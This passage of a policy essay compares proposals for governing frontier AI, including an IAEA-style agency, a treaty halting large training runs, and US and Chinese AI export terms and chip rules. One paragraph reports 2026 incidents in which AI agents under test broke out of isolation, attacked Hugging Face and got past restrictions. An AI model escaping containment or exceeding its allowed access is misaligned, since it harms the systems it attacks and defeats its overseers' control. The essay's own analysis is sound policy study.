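Belfield's inspection agency, the International AI Agency, would have two roles modeled on the IAEA's. It would write safeguards and check that states follow them, and it would help spread the benefits of AI.

The system would start with national rules requiring developers to notify their government when planning a training run above about 10^26 operations. Later, developers might also have to submit a risk assessment and wait for approval. Governments would raise the threshold over time so that it covered only a few of the largest systems. The agency would align these rules across countries and check that each government enforced them.

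The agency would gain inspection powers slowly. Its staff would first check what companies publish against what they had promised. They would then try out remote monitoring that can show whether a chip is in use without revealing what it is computing. Auditors would not enter data centres until the fifth and last phase, when they might examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering. Belfield points out that the IAEA did not have its standard agreement on inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after it opened.

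Members of a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would stop exporting large quantities of advanced chips to any state that did not meet the agency's safeguards. They would resume exports once the state complied.

American policy has since moved away from this plan. Belfield listed a US executive order among the national regimes the agency could build on, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and testing before release is now voluntary. The agency could compare voluntary practices, but the United States has no licensing rule whose enforcement it could confirm.

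### A treaty to halt frontier training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose much stricter limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, and that states should stop its development until they know how to control it, which may take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for such a halt. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), combined elements of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

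The 2025 draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for any above 10^22. Some models that anyone can already download took more than 10^24 operations to train. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale.

To make the ban enforceable, the draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as assumed earlier for this chip, they would need almost five years to reach the banned level:

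10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds

The same chips would pass 10^22 operations in about 18 days, so a small hidden cluster could break the approval rule in that time. The limit on chips therefore protects the ban much more than it protects the approval rule.

Better algorithms would weaken the ban too. If their efficiency tripled each year, then after two years the 16 chips could take about 200 days to train a model equal to one at today's banned level. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

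| | Belfield's agency | The draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Probably the United States and its allies, without China | As many states as possible, led by the United States and China |
| Trigger | About 10^26 operations | Approval above 10^22 operations, ban above 10^24 |
| Inspection | Published reports, then remote checks, then data-centre audits | Continuous checks at large sites; access to suspected sites within 24 hours |
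| Voting rule | Left open | Consensus on an Executive Council |
| Penalty | No large imports of advanced chips | More monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |

### Who could still block a decision

Belfield's plan avoids a Chinese or Russian veto by leaving those countries out and relying on control of the chip supply. Many steps of chip production have only one to three companies worldwide, nearly all of them in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Those five could together cut off a state that broke the rules, but each would also have considerable power to obstruct. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, so a ban on that equipment would fail without Dutch cooperation.

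Scher and colleagues keep the veto but give it to fewer states. The Executive Council at first consists only of the United States and China. It decides by consensus, and each member can overrule the treaty's technical staff. Other parties can suggest amendments but have no vote on them, so no third country could hold up the treaty as Russia held up the autonomous weapons talks. The council could later admit new members, each with its own veto.

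The effect of a veto depends on which rule applies when states fail to reach consensus. Deadlock in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) leaves states free to develop autonomous weapons, whereas under the draft treaty it would leave the training ban in place, because permanently raising the threshold would require consensus. Deadlock would, however, end emergency restrictions. The director-general could tighten a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless every council member accepted it.

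The veto does the most damage to inspections. A surprise inspection needs the council's consensus, so the United States and China could each prevent one on its own territory. The drafters modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The draft also appears to require consensus to find that a party has broken the rules. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) criticises the nuclear regime for letting states with Security Council vetoes shield themselves and their allies, and this draft would repeat the problem. The draft partly compensates by placing permanent inspectors at large sites and by allowing both powers to rely on their own intelligence services.

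Its other remedy is to let states act alone. Any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The action must be proportionate and normally a last resort, but the party need not ask the council first. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

This avoids the veto but carries considerable risk, because a government acting on a mistaken or dishonest suspicion could cite the treaty to justify an attack. States outside the treaty would not have consented to such attacks. The UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties, allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Scher and colleagues invoke self-defence, and argue that states would act against such a threat anyway, so the limits are better written down in advance. The treaty's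 council would review each action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block criticism of its own strike.

A government that cannot block a decision may still be able to leave the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a cap on training compute should end. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to the cap and that nobody can switch off another state's chips. Under those conditions, a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. Finke found that none of the older treaties surveyed, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, sets conditions for ending the whole treaty.

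Finke proposes a fixed initial period, with an organisation founded at its start. When the period ended, the organisation would specify the conditions under which AI development could safely proceed. A member could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months, so members would be free to respond by the time an outsider had built one. But short notice also makes the agreement easier to abandon, and the remaining members would have little time to persuade a government to stay.

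### Endorsements and the UN's decision

In 2023, Sam Altman and other leaders of OpenAI called for an oversight body similar to the IAEA, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that year that he would react favourably to a new UN agency for AI and suggested the IAEA as a model, according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*. Belfield says the Pope also supported the idea, but that it drew criticism partly because nobody had offered a substantive plan.

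Guterres convened an advisory body on AI in October 2023, with 39 members from 33 countries serving in a personal capacity (UN, 2024). Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, released on 19 September 2024, considered an agency but did not recommend one. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology and a member of the body, told reporters that an agency was not needed for now, "but it's not saying that we would never need something like that". Another member, Viveros Álvarez, told Silicon Republic that the group did not "yet" recommend an agency with enforcement functions (*UN AI body*).

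The report instead proposed lighter institutions, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards and a global fund. Chesterman, who was the advisory body's principal researcher, recalls that at a UN summit that September there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. Governments agreed only to the panel and the dialogue. In a later attempt to revive the idea of an agency, described in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Robinson (2025) proposed that the UN convene one by 2028, after immediate negotiations between the United States and China.

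Company leaders returned to the subject in 2026 with a different request. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had quit that month, saying that AI could kill all humans.

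Unlike the 2023 appeal, Amodei's three steps do not depend on founding an agency, and companies can take the first without government involvement. Outside evaluators would give the public more information, but they would do little to reassure a rival state unless it had some say in choosing them. Coordinating the pace across countries would still require an agreement between governments and a way to verify compliance.

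### How the nuclear agency came about

The nuclear precedent began with a failed proposal. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report, written for the US government, proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mining onwards. That June, Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the UN, with an added provision barring permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the punishment of violators.

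The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. Hatz's review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history covers several explanations for the failure, including Cold War tension, secrecy and concern for national sovereignty. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, argue that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China could see an AI agreement that locked in the current American lead in much the same way.

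The IAEA, founded in 1957, was far more modest than the authority Baruch had proposed. It grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civil nuclear technology. Its statute required it to promote that technology and to ensure, as far as it could, that its help did not serve military purposes. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power plants. Governments could accept the agency more easily because it left national weapons programmes alone.

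The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, it became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for access to civil nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament negotiations. The treaty did not cap the superpowers' own arsenals, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s.

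Some of these conditions hold for AI. The United States and China both want to keep dangerous capabilities from others. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Swiss security institute GCSP, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Access to advanced chips could also help persuade other states to join, as access to reactors once did.

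Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of a stable balance in AI and see a benefit in restraint. Finke estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months, a gap small enough for both governments to believe they can win. Inspectors also have no equivalent of uranium to measure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that an IAEA for AI could copy "the institutional form without its epistemic foundation". To address this, Belfield proposes monitoring the training run instead of the finished model.

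The nuclear history therefore offers stronger support for an agency that keeps frontier AI from spreading than for one that restrains the United States and China. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it can show which policies would fail for AI and remind governments that their predecessors seriously considered handing a decisive technology over to an international body.

### Objections to an agency

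Many critics say governments do not agree on the danger. Belfield accepts there is no scientific consensus on the risks of future models, but expects tests of new models to supply evidence. The GCSP article claims that the major powers already share four fears: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that escape control. It also says rules in several countries are converging on a threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 operations for extra scrutiny.

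This agreement helps Belfield more than it helps Scher and colleagues. Their treaty is motivated by fear of losing control of AI, which the article calls the most debated of the four fears. They would also ban training at a level 100 to 1,000 times lower than the proposed threshold. A government may accept tests for models that could help a terrorist and still see no reason to stop building better models.

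An agency could also concentrate power. Belfield concedes that a club of chip suppliers would face a long-standing complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it allows some states a dangerous capability and denies it to others. Large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might object. The draft treaty would concentrate power further, since it would let two governments amend everyone's obligations and have officials monitor researchers' careers.

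Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might gain control of superintelligence. Their reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close and somebody can control it. If it is distant, the surveillance would begin now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. They also don't explain why other parties should have no vote. An elected council could represent those parties, though each added veto would slow decisions.

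Speed is a problem for both designs. Eleven years passed between Baruch's plan and the IAEA, and another eleven before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield says that building the AI institutions "may take years or decades", while the capabilities they would govern change within months. Both proposals start small to address this. Belfield would build on the existing safety institutes and summits, and Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building. But the safety institutes have since shifted their emphasis towards security, and the summits towards investment. If an agency cannot be created until those forums mature, the technology it was meant to inspect could spread first.

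The hardest objection to answer is that the leading states do not want an agency with real powers. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist and expect it to appear once leaders understand the risk. They may be right, but leaders who understand the risk could also decide to race, especially if they think their rival will cheat. Belfield's plan can proceed without China but not without the United States. Member governments would also have to control the private firms that, as Chesterman stresses, hold much of the power over frontier AI.

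### Whether the incidents of 2026 were a turning point

Chesterman argues that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War, the UN followed the Second, and the IAEA followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He acknowledges that states can sometimes act quickly without a war, as they did with the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He cites climate change as a slow crisis that has not produced enough action despite fairly clear science.

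The nuclear case fits this argument only partly. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who found that the atomic bomb made radical proposals respectable between 1944 and 1951. None of those proposals succeeded, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened twelve years after Hiroshima, was much weaker than the agency Baruch had wanted. The shock of the bomb led governments to consider creating an agency, but the superpowers' interests determined what it could do.

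Waiting for a crisis makes little sense to anyone who fears extinction, because nobody would survive to learn from it. Scher and colleagues want limits in place before a dangerous system exists, partly because inspectors would otherwise have to monitor both its use and the training of its successors.

The AI incidents of 2026 were serious enough to change what companies did. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. OpenAI paused some of its training in August. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused more training in September, after another agent got past its restrictions, and shelved a planned model.

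Governments responded more cautiously. Chesterman saw signs by mid-2026 that fears about cybersecurity were changing American thinking, though testing stayed voluntary. Days after the September agreement with China on an incident channel, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord, also voluntary, on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. It is hard to tell how much of this the incidents caused, since the American and Chinese governments were already discussing AI before July.

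None of these measures created an international inspector or a binding limit on training. The incidents seem to have made pausing a model respectable among AI companies, which it was not a year earlier. Even after the incidents, neither leading government has yet agreed to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, which both the draft treaty and any agency that included the two countries would require.

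## The terms on which AI is exported

The United States already sets conditions on data centres abroad that use American chips, and it needs no treaty to do so. Most countries get most of their advanced chips, models or cloud services from foreign companies, so they must accept a seller's terms or find another seller. Several researchers have proposed using this dependence to spread safety rules. Whether this would work depends on how firmly export terms can bind buyers and on what rival suppliers require.

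### How an export can carry rules

An export licence is permission from the seller's government. American law covers many chips made abroad with American technology, so a chip from a Taiwanese factory may need an American licence before it can go to Malaysia. The licence can limit who uses the chips and where and require the operator to keep records. If the operator breaks the terms, the US government cannot easily recover the chips, but it can fine the companies involved and refuse further shipments.

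A supplier's contract can prohibit uses that no government has banned. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military intelligence unit, after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said its terms did not allow mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move the data to another provider, so the surveillance may have continued without Microsoft.

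Engineers can also build a rule into the product. A chip could report its location, or stop working unless the supplier renews a digital key. Such features may deter buyers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that someone could track its H20 chip or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied that this was possible.

A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw the service at any time, and its government can order it to. In 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models and later lifted them, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), an article from the Berlin policy institute GPPi. Foreign customers can therefore lose access when American policy changes, even if they have kept to their contracts.

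### The tier rule of January 2025

Days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. All other countries, including 17 of the EU's 27 members, were in the middle tier. Each could receive chips with a combined processing score of 790 million through 2027. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit was:

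790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

Companies that met American security standards could buy more than the limit. American and allied cloud companies could also apply for a general authorisation to build in the middle tier, but could place no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one country there. A middle-tier government could double its national limit by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the United States. The rule therefore offered access in exchange for accepting conditions, though these mainly protected the technology from theft and resale.

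Microsoft and Nvidia argued that the limits would push middle-tier countries towards Chinese suppliers. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply two days later, so nobody knows how many governments would have changed their laws to get more chips.

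### The Gulf agreements

The Trump administration replaced the general limits with separate deals, beginning with the president's visit to the Gulf that month. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones. Reuters reported a preliminary plan to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The first approvals for Gulf companies, in November 2025, were for far fewer chips.

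| Date | Buyer | What the United States allowed | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | G42 (UAE) and Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, or their equivalent | Security and reporting requirements |
| July 2026 | UAE government agencies and approved companies | Advanced chips without a licence | Approval by name; two UAE companies to become American or reapply |
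| November 2026 | Qatar | Up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 | Controls on physical and remote access; checks on customers |

The July rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), makes access to chips depend on a company's ownership. Two AI companies based in the UAE can import chips without a licence, but they must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep this exemption. Approved American companies and their UAE subsidiaries also qualify. Other companies in the UAE, including state-owned ones, still need a licence unless the US Commerce Department approves them by name.

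Qatar's deal also favours American operators. Of the 300,000 chips, the U.S. Department of Commerce will authorise up to 200,000 for data centres in Qatar that US companies run and up to 100,000 for QAI, the national AI company, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the American government's new term for AI.) Deliveries could be lower than these limits.

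Even QAI's share would be enough for frontier training. If its chips were no better than the H100, which delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 100,000 of them could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Belfield's proposed agency would start scrutinizing training runs at that size. The department's announcement mentions no limit on training and no duty to test the resulting model.

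### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote full-stack export packages, which combine chips, data centres, models, security and applications from one country. According to *Promoting the Stack*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, White House science adviser Kratsios explained that governments in poorer countries struggled to choose among separate American products, while Chinese companies sold complete systems that were easy to understand.

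The department invited proposals from consortia of companies between April and June 2026 and received 78. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that it named the first 33 on 16 November. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* reports that 19 companies lead these consortia, some leading more than one, and that selection brings government support but no export contract. American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". The sellers get faster licence reviews and help obtaining federal finance.

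Each package must cover all five layers of the technology. The department expects at least 51% of the hardware's value to come from the United States, though CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime* notes that a proposal can miss this target and still succeed. The model must come from a company under American majority ownership. A consortium cannot include a Chinese company or use a Chinese open-weight model. A foreign "national champion", such as France's Mistral, may supply the model in exceptional cases, but only in its home country.

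These terms place nearly all the duties on the sellers. A buyer does not have to adopt an AI law, report incidents or have its models tested. To get the package, it must take a mostly American system, although it could still run Chinese models on other machines. IAPS found it unclear whether buyers could use the computing capacity for purposes not specified in a consortium's proposal.

From 30 November, companies can also apply for support with a single foreign deal without covering every layer. This is more flexible, but it weakens the plan to sell complete American systems.

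The programme gives the US government little power over a buyer who can get the same products without it, because the government has no opportunity to ask for anything in return when a deal doesn't need its help. Chip companies already sell to most countries without a licence. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Just Security, 2026), Winter-Levy and Tawil urge the administration to use the programme for economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway.

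### The licensing rule of November 2026

On the day it named the consortia, the administration also released a rule that makes some exports harder. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls American exports. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, formally removes the 2025 tiers and adds two main requirements.

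The first concerns Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence for advanced chips if it gives companies from China or other embargoed countries access to chips with a combined score above 12 million. TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With 750 H100s, matching the roughly 4 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-R1 would take about five months:

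4 × 10^24 ÷ (750 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.3 × 10^7 seconds

The rule therefore allows small-scale work but makes it slow to train a large model at one site. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among connected buildings.

The rule still applies after the sale. If a data centre later starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, it needs new American authorisation for chips it already has, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters must also obtain information about how a data centre checks its customers. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing future supplies.

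The bureau may not have the authority to do this. It used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside its rules, and it had supported a bill in Congress to extend its powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Operators of data centres abroad might therefore challenge the rule, but few will want a legal dispute with the government that licenses their future shipments.

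The rule's other main requirement is a licence for any advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, so an Indonesian cloud company needs a licence to get chips for a data centre in Jakarta even when an American competitor there does not.

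### What the American conditions are for

Most of the published security conditions aim to keep chips and computing power from China. They cover who enters a building, who logs in remotely and who owns the customer. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party welcomed the November rule, saying the best chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

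The main aim of the exports programme is market share. Applicants had to name the foreign competition in their target countries, and a proposal generally had a stronger case where American companies were competing with Chinese ones, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* lists technological dominance and the spread of American "standards and governance models" as goals. For frontier models, however, a buyer that copied American governance would mostly be adopting voluntary testing.

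These two aims can conflict. Stricter checks on customers reduce sales, and quick approvals make diversion easier. The departments seem to disagree about the balance. The Commerce Department published the November rule, but its Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of a split within the government.

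Safety, meaning the prevention of harm from the AI systems themselves, plays a much smaller part. The November rule mentions weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but only as things that hostile countries might pursue. It does not require an approved company in Qatar or Texas to check whether its own model could help someone build a weapon. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule also removed the 2025 licence requirement for the weights of the most capable closed models, though that requirement too was mainly a defence against theft.

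Even so, some of the same checks would be useful for safety. A data centre operator that knows its customers and how much computing power each uses could report unusually large training runs. The United States would only have to change what it asks operators to look for.

### What China offers

China's most widely used AI exports are models that anyone can download for free. Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models, usually under licences that allow commercial use. Researchers at MIT and the model-hosting company Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly ahead of American developers. By August 2026 several Chinese open-weight models were competing near the technological frontier, according to GPPi.

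Huawei makes and sells AI chips under the name Ascend, along with the servers, networks and cloud software that a data centre needs. The company has expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*. But it cannot make enough chips. In June 2025 an American official estimated that Huawei would produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for customers in China. Output has probably grown since, but Qatar alone may now import 300,000 American chips by the end of 2028.

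American pressure also discourages buyers of Chinese chips. When the Commerce Department withdrew the tier rule in May 2025, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips, even outside the United States, risked breaking American export law. A week later a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 of them, but her office retracted the remarks within a day.

China can also lend the money. In 2019 Kenya agreed to buy a data centre and related services from Huawei for Konza, a planned technology city, with about $170 million in low-interest Chinese finance. The project predates the current demand for AI chips, but it shows how a government can get a builder, equipment and a loan in one agreement. The US Export–Import Bank had over $100 billion in unused lending capacity in 2025, according to IAPS, so the United States could offer similar terms.

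Training is the cheapest part of the offer. In September 2024 China promised ten AI workshops and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025, and WAICO plans to train specialists too. Engineers who learn on Huawei's software may prefer it when they advise their governments on what to buy.

China sets fewer conditions than the United States on how a buyer runs its data centres and chooses its customers, but its loans can carry other conditions. How China Lends (Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, 2021), a study of 100 Chinese loan contracts with foreign governments, found that the lender could often cancel the loan and demand repayment if the borrower made major changes to its laws or policies. A buyer that borrows from a Chinese bank may therefore avoid American inspections but give China some influence over the laws and policies of the buyer's country.

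### Why a downloaded model escapes its supplier

An open-weight model also comes with a licence, and some licences prohibit harmful uses. The developer can sue a company that breaks the terms, but may never learn of the breach because it cannot monitor how the model is used.

| | Chips under an export licence | Model rented through the cloud | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see how the buyer uses it | The operator, and the exporting government through reports and inspections | The supplier | Only the user and whoever hosts the machines |
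| What the supplier's side can stop | New chips, repairs and updates | All use, at once | Only the release of later versions |
| Can the buyer remove built-in limits? | With difficulty | Usually not | Yes, by training the model further |

In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions about subjects that the Chinese government censors, and published the retrained model. Users can remove a model's refusal to help with weapons in much the same way. Retraining therefore helps buyers that distrust a supplier's politics, but it also makes exports less likely to spread safety rules.

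Buyers still need chips to run a large model. A country that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on American chips remains subject to American licences, though it has few obligations to the Chinese developer. The United States can therefore influence who runs Chinese models at scale, while China has almost no influence over this once the models are published.

### Exchanging access for safeguards

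The usual precedent for making access conditional is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states accept inspections in exchange for civil technology. Three proposals apply a similar bargain to AI.

The closest copy is Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which would make large chip exports depend on an agency's safeguards. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace (2024) takes its name from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech and adds a promise to share benefits. Trager and colleagues' scheme (2023) relies mainly on trade in finished goods, though members could also withhold chips.

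| | Secure Chips Agreement | Chips for Peace | Certification scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a state must do | Meet an agency's safeguards on frontier training | Regulate its own frontier AI, share the benefits and help prevent outsiders from undercutting the rules | Pass an audit of how it regulates AI |
| What it gets | Large imports of advanced chips | Chips, and a share of the benefits of safe AI | Trade with other certified states |
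| What happens to outsiders | No large chip imports from members | Members restrict their access to chips and cloud computing | Members refuse goods made with AI there, and possibly withhold chips |

O'Keefe's design is the most generous to importing states, because they would benefit even if they never trained a frontier model. It also requires more of suppliers. The nuclear treaty's promise of disarmament negotiations has produced fewer results than its inspections of states without nuclear weapons, so importing states would have reason to ask for the benefits in advance. A supplier could, for example, guarantee a fixed amount of computing power for ten years.

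Chips also differ from reactors in how buyers use them. Many countries wanted nuclear power and had no plan to build a bomb, so they gave up little by accepting inspections. But the same AI data centre can serve hospitals in the morning and train a frontier model at night. Safeguards must therefore check how the buyer uses the chips, as well as whether they are still in the building.

### How certification would work for one state

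Suppose a country called Norvia exports $60 billion of goods a year. Its national AI company owns 20,000 chips similar to the H100, enough to perform about 7 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Trager and colleagues leave many details open, so the figures and thresholds here are invented.

1. Norvia's parliament passes a law based on the organisation's standards. Developers must notify a regulator before any training run above 10^25 operations, test the finished model for agreed dangers and report serious incidents. The national company is large enough to fall under the law.
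2. The government applies for certification. It sends the organisation its law, the regulator's budget and a list of large data centres.
3. Auditors visit the regulator. They choose one of the company's notifications and ask who read the test results, and what the regulator could have done if the results had been bad.
4. They discover that the regulator has three technical staff, who accepted the company's summary without seeing the tests. The organisation gives Norvia a year to correct this.
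5. Norvia hires more staff, passes a second audit and receives its certificate. Members accept its AI-made goods and approve its chip orders.
6. Two years later the company trains a large model without notifying anyone. The regulator notices the data centre's electricity use but does nothing, because the ministry that owns the company tells it to wait. The next audit uncovers this and the organisation suspends the certificate.

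At this point the members have to act. If 60% of Norvia's exports go to members, and producers use AI in a tenth of those goods, $3.6 billion of trade is at risk each year. That is far more than a regulator costs, so Norvia has a strong reason to comply. But producers will use AI in more goods. If the share reached half, suspension would cut off $18 billion of trade and hurt the members that buy those goods, which might make them less willing to enforce it. Customs officers also could not tell from a shirt or a spreadsheet whether AI had helped to make it. Members would have to either trust producers' declarations or block whole categories of goods and defend the ban under World Trade Organization rules.

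Aviation offers an example of such a penalty. In 2015 international auditors found serious faults in how Thailand supervised its airlines. The United States then lowered Thailand's safety rating, which prevented Thai airlines from opening new American routes. Thailand had good reason to reform, but it did not regain the rating until 2025, almost ten years later, and AI changes much faster than aircraft do.

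The November export rule already contains part of this idea. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may restrict their exports to the United States or make chips harder for them to buy. This would hold a government responsible for companies on its territory, as certification would. But under the rule, the United States alone decides which countries have failed, and it has not published a standard a country could meet to avoid the penalty.

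### Whether the leverage would last

A buyer will accept conditions on the better product as long as it is still worth more to them than the alternative. Suppose an American data centre is worth 100 to a government and a Chinese one is worth 70. The United States can then impose conditions that reduce the value of its data centre to the buyer by up to 30. If Huawei improves the Chinese offer to 90, the United States will lose the sale if its conditions reduce that value by more than 10.

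Safety conditions are easier to secure if they demand little of the importing government. Giving notice of large training runs and reporting incidents is a small burden. Making a national company American or avoiding Chinese models requires a government to spend much more money and give up much more independence. All these conditions use up the same leverage, so each one that protects the exporter's market share leaves less room for safety conditions.

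The advantage is currently large for chips, because Huawei has few to export, but small for many uses of models, because good Chinese models are free to download. The United States can also shrink its advantage by using it, since each delayed shipment or restricted model gives foreign governments more reason to pay for an alternative, even an inferior one.

Nuclear suppliers have faced this problem for decades. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main suppliers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, then began to agree on common conditions, so that a buyer could not get looser terms by turning to another supplier. From 1992 they required inspections of all of a buyer's civil and military nuclear sites, unless the buyer was one of the five recognised nuclear powers. But in 2008 the United States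 persuaded the other suppliers to exempt India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China also went on building reactors in Pakistan, another country outside the treaty. The common conditions constrained most buyers, but failed when a major supplier valued a particular buyer more than the rule.

A deal that trades access to AI for safeguards would last longer if China asked for the same safeguards as the United States. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate on nuclear safeguards because neither wanted its customers to acquire the bomb. China and the United States both want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, but each also wants to win the other's customers. China could more easily agree to a shared condition on chips than to one on models, because Huawei can refuse to ship chips, while Chinese developers cannot recall the models they have already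 published.

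## What importing states can do about the rules

Rwanda and Japan both depend on imported AI, but Japan has far more to bargain with. An importing state's influence over the rules depends on what it can offer suppliers, what it can refuse them and how many other governments will act with it.

### Small states and middle powers

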